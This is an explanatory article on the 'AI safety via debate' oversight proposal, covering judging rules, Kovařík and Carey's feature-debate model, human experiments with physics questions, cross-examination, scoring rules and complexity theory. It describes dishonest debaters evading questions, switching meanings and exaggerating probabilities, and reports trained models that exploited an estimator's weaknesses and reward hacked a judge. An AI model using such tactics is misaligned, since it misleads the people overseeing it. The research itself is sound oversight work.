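A more trusting judge who gives her honest opinion may stop rewarding honesty once the debaters have become honest. Demski understood the intended equilibrium as one where the debater who answers first gives the best answer, which leaves the other to defend a plausible lie. A judge who knows this will believe the first debater and dismiss the second one's objections as probable lies. Even if the second debater catches the first in a false statement, the judge may decide that it was a slip that doesn't affect the answer. The first debater can then start lying without being punished.

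Demski also considered two stricter rules. The first, which school debating judges often use, treats a statement as true if nobody answers it, but this rewards whoever speaks last. Under the second, the first debater caught in a falsehood loses. Alice's best response is then to say "92" and refuse to explain, because the judge can't catch her in a false subtotal if she never gives one, while she can attack every subtotal Bob gives. If the judge trusts Alice by default, she wins.

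Christiano answered the next day with a rule that depends on how much of the debate is left. When no steps remain, the judge makes her best guess. When steps remain and nobody objects to a statement, she assumes the debater could have defended it in those steps. If someone objects, the debaters spend the rest of the debate on the disputed statement. Under the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, the winner of that dispute won the whole debate.

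With this rule, Alice can no longer win by staying silent, because Bob has justified his answer and she has neither justified hers nor challenged his. If she challenges a true subtotal, she loses the smaller dispute. The rule also requires the judge to accept undisputed subtotals, which is necessary for the sum to work.

Christiano acknowledged that nobody knew how much a judge could safely infer from a debater's ability to defend a statement for a given number of steps. Demski worried about circular arguments with a loop too long for the debate to expose. Christiano replied that at the last step the judge accepts only what is evident to her, so she would be unsure of the last claim in the loop and therefore of everything that depends on it. This keeps her from believing the circular argument, but she would be equally unsure of a true answer that takes more steps to justify than the debate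 allows.

### Free answers and assigned sides

Much of the trouble with a trusting judge came from Demski's assumption that the second debater must disagree with the first. The 2018 rules allow both to give the same answer. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested a scoring rule for debates under those rules. The judge states a probability *p*₁ that Alice's answer is correct and a probability *p*₂ that Bob's is. Alice receives *p*₁ − *p*₂ and Bob receives *p*₂ − *p*₁.

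If Alice and Bob both give the best answer, each receives 0. If Bob switches to a worse answer, and the judge gives it a probability of 0.3 and Alice's a probability of 0.9, Bob receives the difference, −0.6. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium as long as the judge ends up ranking the answers correctly.

Demski objected that the two debaters are usually the same neural network, so they might start giving the same answer long before they found a good one, leaving them nothing to argue about. Kosoy didn't see why they would settle for a score of 0 when a better answer could score higher, but she accepted that they would have less reason to look for flaws in each other's answers. Rohin Shah, who writes *The Alignment Newsletter*, proposed discarding debates in which the answers matched and drawing new ones. He also suggested a bonus for varied answers that developers would phase out during training.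 Demski thought some version of this would probably work.

Kosoy had always pictured debate differently, with a yes-or-no question and a side assigned to each debater. Most of the later experiments used this format. The judge doesn't know in advance which side is right, so she has no reason to trust one debater more than the other. Demski agreed that this largely removed his objection to honest judging.

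Requiring one debater to defend a falsehood in every debate also changes what debate is supposed to achieve. There can be no equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth, so the hope becomes that the false side will usually be exposed, given enough time.

Assigned sides also make it harder to give the right answer to a badly framed question. Demski relayed the criticism that many complicated questions have answers such as "it depends" or "both are wrong", and that debaters who have to say yes or no will argue about what the question means. If debaters can choose their own answers, they can point out the mistake in the question, but the judge then has to decide whether two differently worded answers conflict. For example, an engineer and an economist might give answers to a question about irrigation that are hard to compare.

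### Refutations of refutations

In the dispute about the sum, the honest debater can split a true answer into parts until the judge can check one. The assumption that people can handle hard questions this way is called factored cognition. Demski doubted it, and in December 2020 he tried to argue for debate without assuming it in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

Demski started from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if a proposal would lead to a terrible world, there is some way to explain to a person why it would be terrible. He extended this from bad proposals to bad arguments, assuming that every bad argument has a "defeater", meaning a refutation that convinces the judge. Under this assumption, bad refutations have defeaters too, so if Alice convinces the judge with a false objection, Bob can always answer it.

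Demski's debaters take turns, and the judge scores each statement immediately, assuming nobody will refute it. A debater who seems to defeat the previous statement gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing scores 0. The debate may end at random after any turn.

In his example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill he has found. One AI debater tells him to buy a kitten. The other objects that he might have to move to an apartment that bans pets, and says he should take donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the first debater has −2 points and the second has 1. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that his colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. This convinces the judge too, the second debater concedes, and both finish with −1.

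The larger penalty is meant to make a losing debater concede instead of lying. Suppose a lie earns 1 point, and there is a 10% chance that the debate ends before the opponent refutes it. If being refuted cost only 1 point, the liar would expect to gain 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points, so lying would be worthwhile. When it costs 2, the liar expects 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points and does better to concede.

These scores don't add up to zero, a kind of change Kovařík had warned against that July. Demski accepted that the warning applied whenever the debaters weren't already honest. If convincing false refutations are always available, each debater can gain a point at any time by making the other lose two. A sensible debater may then concede early to avoid losing more points, which would leave lies unanswered.

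Shah pressed this point in the comments. Suppose Alice opens with a lie and Bob has an honest refutation. Bob gains 1 point by using it, but then loses 2 if Alice finds a convincing false reply. If the chance of that is *q*, he expects 1 − 2*q* points, so he should speak only if *q* is below one half. Under zero-sum scoring, Bob would have no reason to stay silent, because he already loses if Alice's lie stands. Demski agreed that this was really bad for his proposal and that one half was a demanding limit if it had to hold in every case. He conceded that he hadn't argued much for abandoning zero-sum scoring.

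Shah pointed out that if every true argument has a convincing false refutation, true and false arguments look the same from inside the game, even if every false argument also has a convincing refutation that debaters can find. Honesty then couldn't be the only equilibrium under any scoring rule. But if honest arguments reach a point, before the debate ends, where no false refutation would convince the judge, the dishonest debater has no convincing reply, and ordinary zero-sum scoring is enough to make honesty the winning strategy.

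Demski didn't want to assume that much. He thought it more natural to assume that every claim has some convincing counterargument, and that false counterarguments are harder to find. On this view, training might still produce honest debaters, but nothing in the game would keep sufficiently clever debaters honest.

Shah also wanted to require each debater to address the other's argument. Demski noted that without such a rule, a debater could ignore that argument and build a rival case. He imagined one debater proving that 2 + 2 = 4 while the other claims the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 5 is one less than 6. If the honest debater asks which step of its proof is wrong, the other can say that it doesn't know, but that its own argument shows some step must be. The debate may then end before anyone finds the error in the false argument.

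Even when honesty wins, the winning answer may not be the true one. Demski imagined that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates and that no evidence of this survives. Two honest debaters could only agree that nobody knows what Plato ate. People should want that answer from them, but it falls short of the truth.

### A mathematical model of debate

Kovařík and Carey had already found a way to measure that distance. Their 2019 model begins with things that the designer of a debate can't change:

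- a set of possible worlds, with a probability for each
- the possible questions and answers
- a measure of how far each answer is from the truth in each world
- the experiments that a judge could run to learn something about the world.

The designer of a debate chooses which answers to allow, what the debaters may say, when the debate ends, which experiment the judge runs and how she rewards the debaters. Both debaters see the real world, choose their answers at the same time and then argue in turns. The judge runs one experiment and assigns zero-sum rewards. The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome, and the error is its distance from the truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the error is zero in every possible world whenever both debaters play equilibrium strategies.

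The general model of debate in "(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?" is too broad to calculate much with, so the paper studies a simple case called feature debate, based on the 2018 game with handwritten digits. A world is an infinite list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1. The answer to a question is the value of some function *f* of those features, which also lies between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no questions, 1 means yes and 0 means no. In each of *N* rounds, each debater reveals the true value of one feature. The model leaves out lies about features because a debater can point out an opponent's lie, and the judge can check any one feature and punish the liar.

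The judge starts with the correct probabilities and updates them correctly on every feature she sees. Her final belief *b* is the average value of *f* over the worlds that remain possible, weighted by their probabilities. She has one weakness, which is that she doesn't allow for the debaters having picked the features to suit themselves. If Alice answered *a*₁ and Bob answered *a*₂, Alice's reward is

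|*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|,

and Bob's is the same number with the opposite sign. For example, if the judge ends at 0.7 after Alice answered 0.9 and Bob answered 0.4, Alice is 0.2 away and Bob is 0.3 away. Alice receives 0.1 and Bob receives −0.1.

The debater who gave the higher answer tries to push the judge's belief up, and the other tries to push it down. Her final belief can depend on who speaks last. Call it *low* if the debater pushing down has the last word, and *high* if the debater pushing up does. Kovařík and Carey prove that when the speaking order is random, the optimal answers are exactly those from *low* to *high*. The error is then the distance from the truth to *low* or *high*, whichever is farther. Telling the truth is the only optimal strategy if *low* and *high* both equal the truth.

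Honesty is the winning strategy if the question depends on no more than *N* features. Each debater then has enough turns to reveal everything relevant without the other's help, so either can force the judge to the right answer. This guarantee fails at *N* + 1 features. For some questions that depend on that many, the error in the worst world is 1, the maximum. For others, the error averages one half over all worlds.

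### One missing fact

Kovařík and Carey use a parity question as their example of an average error of one half. The question is whether three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, contain an odd number of 1s. In the real world all three are 1, so the right answer is yes, or 1. The debate lasts two rounds.

Before anyone speaks, the judge thinks the total is equally likely to be odd or even. If Alice reveals that the first bit is 1, the other two bits are still as likely to make the total odd as even, so the judge stays at 50%. If she also reveals the second bit, whether the total is odd or even depends on the third, so the judge is still at 50%. Alice now has no turns left, and Bob has used his on irrelevant bits.

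Suppose Alice answers 1, which is true, and Bob answers 0.5. The judge ends at 0.5, so Alice receives |0.5 − 0.5| − |0.5 − 1| = −0.5 and Bob receives 0.5. The honest debater loses, and the only optimal answer is 0.5, which is wrong in every world. With a third round, Alice could reveal all three bits, and the rewards would be reversed.

The judge's belief can also swing from one answer to the other. Suppose each bit has a 1% chance of being 1, but all three are 1. After every turn, the judge is almost certain that no more 1s are coming. The table shows how confident she is that the number of 1s is odd.

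| Bits revealed, all of them 1 | Each bit 50% likely to be 1 | Each bit 1% likely to be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| One | 50% | 98% |
| Two | 50% | 1% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

Kovařík and Carey call both cases unstable debates. In one, the judge always feels she needs more information. In the other, she is always confident and sides with whoever surprised her last.

A question can also be unfair to one side. Suppose the question is whether ten bits are all 1, and they are. Alice has to reveal all ten to prove it, while Bob only has to avoid helping her. If the bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1 and Alice has five turns, the judge ends up giving the true answer a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. If the bits are replaced by features that can take any value between 0 and 1, the judge gives an unseen feature no chance of being exactly 1, so the probability stays at 0 until Alice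 reveals the last feature.

The third kind of difficult question involves distracting evidence. Suppose the right answer is 1, but the question has a clause that makes the answer 0 if one feature is exactly 1, unless a second feature is also exactly 1. The judge considers these exact values so unlikely that the clause doesn't affect her belief, but both features are in fact 1. When Bob reveals the first, the judge's belief falls to 0, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal the second to correct it.

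Alice and Bob have each used one turn and are back where they started, except that Alice has less time left to show why the answer is 1. A question can contain many such clauses, or one that takes five facts to clear up, so that Alice needs five turns to answer Bob's one. If she runs out of turns, the judge goes with a false first impression. People do this in arguments too, by raising objections that take a sentence to state and a page to answer.

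Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for such failures by reversing the speaking order and seeing how much the rewards change. If *low* and *high* are far apart, the debater who speaks second has a large advantage, and the error must be at least half the gap. The test detects the failure in the parity question with unlikely 1s, where the last speaker can make the judge almost certain of either answer. But a small gap is only weak evidence that there is no failure, because the test misses the parity question with evenly balanced bits. There, the judge ends at 50% whoever speaks last, so the gap is zero even though the error is one half.

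### Questions that suit debate better

The parity question is hard because the last bit matters as much as all the others combined. Kovařík and Carey found better results for two kinds of question where that can't happen.

In the first kind, each feature is evidence about a yes-or-no question, and the features are independent of one another given the true answer. Each feature the judge learns therefore multiplies or divides her odds by a fixed amount, whatever else she has heard. Suppose the odds of yes start at 1 to 1. Three features favour yes and multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2. Two features favour no, and each divides the odds by 4. In a two-round debate, both sides use their two strongest features, and the odds end at (8 × 4)/(4 × 4) = 2 to 1, or 67%. A judge who had all five features would reach 4 to 1, or 80%.

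The debate is therefore 13 percentage points off, but the speaking order makes no difference and each debater has only one optimal answer. If both sides use their strongest arguments first, the effect of the missing arguments is also limited. For example, if Alice's latest argument only doubled the odds, three more turns would let her multiply them by at most eight. The judge can stop early once the losing side can no longer catch up.

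In the second kind of question, some features matter less than others by a known amount, and each turn reveals only one binary digit of a feature. Suppose the value of *f* can vary by at most *L*, with the first feature accounting for at most half of that, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. The error after *N* rounds is then at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. With *L* = 1, the error is at most 0.0625 after 16 rounds and less than 0.001 after 100, long before the debaters have revealed everything.

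Weighing the pros and cons of a car and interpreting a survey where each reply counts separately are both close to the first kind of question. In other cases, people rarely know in advance how quickly arguments will lose their force. Kovařík and Carey thought most real debates were less extreme than the parity question, but that people do sometimes go back and forth on important moral questions. They suggested that using AI debate for such questions might be a bad idea.

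### What if the debaters can split the question?

Players in feature debate cannot make a claim larger than a single feature, whereas Irving and colleagues relied on larger claims that an opponent could challenge. In the cat-or-dog game, for example, one player could claim that a brown patch was a dog's ear, and the other could dispute it. Kovařík and Carey listed this restriction among the model's limitations, and a commenter on their introduction to the paper argued that it explained most of the failures.

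The parity question shows how much difference such claims make. Suppose there are eight bits, the number of 1s is odd, and Bob says it is even. Alice asks him whether the number is odd or even in the first four bits and in the last four. His two replies have to agree with his answer, so one of them is false. Alice picks the false one and asks him about the two halves of that group. After three splits, Bob has made a false claim about a single bit, which the judge can check. Ten splits are enough for 1,024 bits, whereas in feature debate Alice would need 1,024 turns.

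The same method works when the question is whether all the bits are 1. If Bob says they aren't, Alice can ask him to name one that is 0. If Bob stalls with distracting evidence, Alice can ask him separately about the original question and the distracting clause. The debate can then go straight to whichever part they disagree about.

This reply is convincing for those examples, but it depends on the assumption Demski tried to avoid. It also needs a judge who accepts claims that nobody disputes. After ten splits of the sum, she has seen one bit out of 1,024, and a judge who believes only what she has seen is still at 50%. The judge in feature debate is like this distrustful judge, so the model shows what can go wrong when the judge doesn't use a rule like Christiano's.

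The commenter also questioned whether all the failures were really failures. In the parity debate with evenly balanced bits, the judge starts and ends at 50%, so the debate neither helps nor misleads her. Kovařík replied that he had imagined someone who doesn't trust his own opinion, becomes fully convinced by a debate and acts on the result. For that person, the distance from the truth is what matters. He thought the right measure would depend on how people use the debate.

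The commenter also found it reasonable for the judge to keep changing her mind in a world as surprising as the one where all three unlikely bits are 1, which has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Kovařík agreed, but pointed out that a judge whose starting probabilities are wrong can be just as unstable in an ordinary world. The commenter replied that every alignment method has to assume that people's information is right to some extent.

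Kovařík accepted that the particular examples disappear once debaters can challenge each other's claims. But he and Carey had meant them to illustrate general problems, which he suspected would return in other forms under better rules. He expected any design to have a limit on how much a debater can explain to a given judge, so that a true claim needing more explanation would lose. It would then be important for debaters to be able to convince the judge that a question is too difficult to explain, without being able to use that excuse for every question.

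## Does an honest argument cost more to make than a dishonest one?

Kovařík's limit on explanation would do little harm unless true answers took longer to defend than false ones. In May 2018, Wei Dai gave two reasons to think they do. OpenAI later found several more in experiments with human debaters, where practised liars could waste the honest side's time, change the subject or change the meaning of a word.

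### Answers that take longer to defend

Wei Dai's first argument was that if developers limit both the length of statements and the number of turns, debaters will favour answers they can defend briefly, such as a program that is fast but badly designed.

Suppose Alice's program is well organised and will stay easy to change for years, while Bob's is disorganised but runs slightly faster. Bob can prove his advantage in one statement by timing both programs. Alice has to explain how her program is organised, which changes are likely and why her design makes them easier. If she runs out of space, Bob wins without having said anything false.

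Irving and colleagues wrote that arguments are usually long because they cover many branches, and that a debate follows only one. Alice could therefore state her conclusion and explain only the part that Bob disputes. This works if the dispute narrows to something the judge can check, such as how many files a programmer must edit to add a feature. It works less well if Alice prefers her design because similar ones have lasted. Barnes told Filan that debate is at best extremely inefficient at drawing out this kind of knowledge. In theory, a debater could claim that its rule of thumb had worked on each half of its training data and invite the opponent to challenge either half, but an efficient model won't have stored how well the rule did on each example.

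Irving replied that this may be a bias towards answers people can be confident of. That is reasonable for factual questions, where a debater can always say "I don't know". But a system that has to write a program can't respond with a vaguer program. The debate would establish only that the program was fast, and the user would get a fast program that is hard to maintain.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code, logic and mathematics and found that it beat consultancy once the judge was capable enough. To test Wei Dai's example, researchers would also have to grade how well the programs were designed and see whether training on debates made their design worse.

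### Attacking the weakest estimate

Wei Dai's second argument concerns answers that rest on several pieces of weak evidence. In the 2018 game, a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points, which would be unfair to an argument whose points are each only probably true. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They said this would need experiments, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

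Suppose Alice makes ten points and assigns each a probability. Her time is limited, so her probabilities contain errors. If she is honest and well calibrated, she is overconfident about as often as she is underconfident. Bob picks five of the ten points, spends twice as long on each as Alice did, and attacks the one she has overstated most. Her errors roughly cancel out over the ten points, but the outcome of the debate now depends on her worst one.

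The effect can be large. Suppose Alice's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and Bob can measure them exactly. If she makes five points, the most overstated one will be nearly 12 percentage points too high on average, whereas if she made only one, her average error would be zero. Bob's tactic therefore penalises answers that need many weak lines of support, even when these add up to a strong case.

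Alice could defend herself by showing that she had estimated as well as anyone could in the time available. Wei Dai thought the judge would then need to know what good reasoning under limited resources looks like, or learn it from Alice. He saw a similar problem in amplification.

Christiano was relatively optimistic that some mechanism, perhaps like the one Wei Dai described, could fix the problem. He also suspected that developers wouldn't need one, because they could train a model to predict how a debate about each subquestion would turn out, as amplification does. Alice's case would then no longer depend only on the point Bob chose.

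### Physics questions and practised liars

For their experiments in the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. An honest debater defended the right answer, and a dishonest debater defended a clearly worse one.

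At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and online workers judged the transcripts. The researchers worried that these workers were rushing, so they switched to smart, motivated judges. The new judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the honest side still didn't win reliably.

Barnes and colleagues then stopped comparing judges' accuracy with statistical baselines and set a stricter target. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes, and they wanted everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage.

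The experimenters wanted questions that confused attentive judges but that the debaters could answer because they understood the physics. A question about slinkies did not qualify, because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily explain why. The experiments therefore left out knowledge that rests only on observation, for which honest arguments may be hardest to make.

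### Evasion and misleading arguments

In free-text debates, a liar could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with another question. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen with varying density. The liar asked what varying density meant, then added a new question to take control of the discussion. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

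The remedy was structured debate. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published in early 2020, a round works like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.

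The judge decides the last dispute after a fixed number of rounds, or when neither debater challenges an objection. Whoever wins that dispute wins the whole debate, so a liar can no longer avoid an objection by changing the subject.

Having both debaters write at the same time was also meant to keep the honest one from spending the debate attacking the liar's argument. Liars often broke the physics problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. Honest debaters who focused on attacking such an argument did worse than those who built their own case. The story debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also began with simultaneous statements, partly so that the first speaker couldn't bias how the judge saw the question. The debaters then took turns, which made the argument easier to follow.

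Splitting arguments into claims allowed a dishonest debater to make a set of true claims that were misleading when taken together, and the honest debater could dispute only one of them. Barnes and Christiano solved this with what they called a meta-debate. Every round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can choose to debate that question and explain why the true claims don't support the dishonest debater's answer.

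Judging each claim as true or false also caused problems. "The king of France is bald" isn't clearly true or false, since France has no king. The researchers therefore asked judges to choose the better of two answers to a question. An honest debater could then say that something was probably true and beat an opponent who claimed to be certain. But Barnes told Filan that deciding which answer is "better" quickly involves the judge's ethics. In American policy debate, she said, teams sometimes argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them, whatever the facts.

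### Making a debater keep to one meaning

A debater can't explain an unfamiliar physical concept precisely in 250 characters, and liars exploited the ambiguity. In one debate, the liar argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean only the ice, or the ice and the air inside it. The liar meant only the ice if the opponent disputed that the displacement increases, and the ice and the air if the opponent disputed that the water would spill over.

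Pointing out the switch took more words than making it, and judges found the explanation hard to follow. They couldn't rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

Barnes first thought of making debaters list in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long. She told Filan that Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later in the debate. The researchers called this cross-examination, and it was the rule Barnes was most pleased with.

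Each time a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of its argument is under attack, so it can't choose a meaning to defend that part. The opponent may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any one of the answers. If the copy always gives the same meaning, the opponent attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the opponent can show the judge a contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

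Barnes and colleagues illustrated the rule with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A liar who says there are five might claim that three of them are no greater than 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both claims are true, but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second claim is false because 7 is the only prime in that range. A liar who can keep changing the definition can answer either objection. Cross-examination forces the liar to choose one definition. The honest debater then attacks the addition if "between" includes 5, and the second claim if it doesn't.

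The researchers couldn't save copies of human debaters, so they devised two substitutes. The first relied on good faith. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the ambiguous statement, agreed on its meaning and replayed the debate from there. In the second, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement had to answer the question instead, which gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant.

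Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples and found that it extends the class of problems debate can settle in theory. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* adopted cross-examination and added tools for inspecting the saved copies' internal workings. But Barnes and colleagues thought a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination. It also rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies, even though all of them are copies of the same model. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

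### Paying to choose the next subject

In a structured debate, someone has to choose which objection to pursue. If the judge chose, they would be guessing, which Barnes compared to knowing nothing about physics and listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The debaters know which mistake is real, but if a rule picks one of them at random to choose the objection, the liar can raise the same question every time it is picked. The debate may then never reach anything the judge can check. Barnes considered this as serious as a dishonest win, because debate would be unusable if liars could always force a draw.

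Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater gives up the points and chooses. If both are, a random draw decides which one gives up the points and chooses.

Suppose a debater loses 1 point for each choice and gains 20 for exposing a false claim. An honest debater who reaches the liar's mistake in five choices nets 15 points, while a liar who makes five choices attacking a sound argument loses 5. But the honest debater has to give up the points first, and recovers them only if they know where the mistake is. The experiments ended with long arguments for false answers in which neither debater could find the mistake.

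### Scoring stated probabilities

Letting debaters state probabilities made it possible to win by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano gave the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. Such claims turn out to be true 98% of the time, and each time the liar looks more accurate. If debaters are trained to win as many debates as possible, they will learn to exaggerate.

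The remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best average score for stating the probability it actually believes. Barnes and Christiano used a logarithmic rule, under which each debater scores the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Stated probability | Score if true (98% of the time) | Score if false (2% of the time) | Average score |
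|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater, 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Liar, 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The liar's average score is worse because it gave the rare outcome only a 0.01% chance. If each debater's reward is its own score minus its opponent's, the game stays zero-sum. The honest debater loses by 0.02 in 98 out of 100 debates and wins by about 5.3 in the other two, so it gains 0.086 per debate on average.

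A debater may also need to say that two claims depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B together prove the honest answer wrong. The honest debater knows that A and B can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If it can only say that each is 50% likely, it seems to accept a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano let debaters make one answer conditional on another, so the honest debater can say that A is 50% likely and that B has a 0% chance of being true if A is true.

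Scoring and payments together also weaken Wei Dai's second objection. Weak evidence usually comes with middling probabilities, where small errors have little effect on the score. If Alice gives a point 80% and Bob's more careful estimate is 70%, he can expect to gain only about 0.03 by attacking it, so even a small payment could make the attack unprofitable. The same 10-point error is worth about 0.17 if Alice said 99% and the better estimate is 89%.

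The judge must be able to tell fairly similar probabilities apart. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of honest arguments for some of the physics questions and split them into small claims. The biggest remaining disagreement about a single claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the liar says 96%, a judge who is 98% sure will expect the liar to score better. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, and thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

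### Which remedies have researchers tested since?

*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (Barnes, August 2020) invited outsiders to argue the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Barnes wanted people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that a dishonest strategy should win. The judges were again online workers, who had five minutes to judge the final round. To select careful readers who were not physicists, the qualifying test required them to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

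Barnes later told Filan she thought the new rules had fixed some problems, including ambiguity and liars who steered debates away from their mistakes. She also said "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. The evidence for each rule is mostly worked examples and participants' impressions, and the researchers often changed several rules at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped.

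Later tests with language models cover only some of the remedies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a game that combines structured debate with stated probabilities. One model, the prover, splits a claim about a story into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks the claim where it predicts the estimator's error is largest, and the process repeats until a stronger model can check what remains. Guan and Hou found that training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and that the models instead learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

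Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't only due to scale, but they used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that sometimes failed to state a valid probability. They also used a different scoring rule, the Brier score, which penalises the estimator by the square of its error. In the example with 98% and 99.99%, the average penalty would be 0.0196 for the honest debater and 0.0200 for the liar. The Brier score therefore discourages exaggeration much less than the logarithmic score does.

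*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a better result from training on mathematics problems. When a single model trained directly on a judge's ratings, the ratings kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. But the paper compares debate with no debate, so it doesn't show which rules of debate matter.

Khan and colleagues' tool for verifying quotations resembles a minor rule from the 2019 experiments that let debaters refer back to earlier text and guaranteed that the reference was accurate. Both prevent a debater from misquoting a text, but they don't show what a debater meant by an ambiguous phrase.

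Researchers have theorized about cross-examination more than they have tested it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) calls it quite natural for language models, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a version in which one side states probabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as a way to make debaters commit to a position, but notes that the first experiments on debate focused on reading comprehension. Nobody seems to have published a test in which language models question saved copies of their opponents. Such a test would be much easier to run than the human version, because making the copy takes only the same model and the transcript up to the disputed statement.

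## Does the complexity-theory argument apply to real, trained systems?

The 2018 paper's theoretical argument came from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, and it assumed perfect debaters. Real debaters have limited computing power and have to learn the game through training, which may leave them playing badly or dishonestly.

### What an opponent adds

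Complexity theorists usually call a problem manageable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If the time doubles with each added symbol, long questions soon take too long to answer. In Irving and colleagues' argument, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm standing in for a busy person, and the debaters can compute anything.

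Suppose the judge can work out whether a given bridge design would carry a given load. Questions she can answer alone belong to the class P. With one adviser, Alice, she can also find out whether some design within a budget would carry the load. There may be too many designs to search, but Alice can give her one that works, and she can check it. Such questions belong to the class NP.

Alice can't show the judge in the same way that a design would survive every possible combination of loads, because there are too many to check. An opponent, Bob, can help by naming the combination most likely to break the bridge. If any combination would break it, a perfect Bob will find one. So if the bridge survives his choice, it would survive all of them. With more rounds, the judge can settle questions that depend on longer chains of moves and replies:

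| Who speaks | What the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *H*(*q*) | P |
| Alice | Is there an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true? | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | Is there an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every *y*? | Σ₂P |
| Both, for a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | The same, with many alternating moves | PSPACE |

Here *q* is the question, *x* and *y* are the debaters' statements, and *H* is the judge's verdict. The last row follows from a textbook result that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a game of this form, which Alice can win exactly when the answer is yes. PSPACE limits memory but not time, so it includes computations that take exponentially long, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, but complexity theorists generally believe they do.

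### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrated the result by asking how many prime numbers there are below some large number. Testing whether one number is prime is easy, but there are far too many numbers to test them all.

Suppose Alice claims in the debate that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven. At least one figure is therefore false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

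| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false figure to point to. The judge only had to do some addition and test one number. About 330 splits would be enough to cover every number of up to 100 digits.

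The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for problems in a slight extension of PSPACE, the number of bits of the transcript she must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length increases that number by a constant amount.

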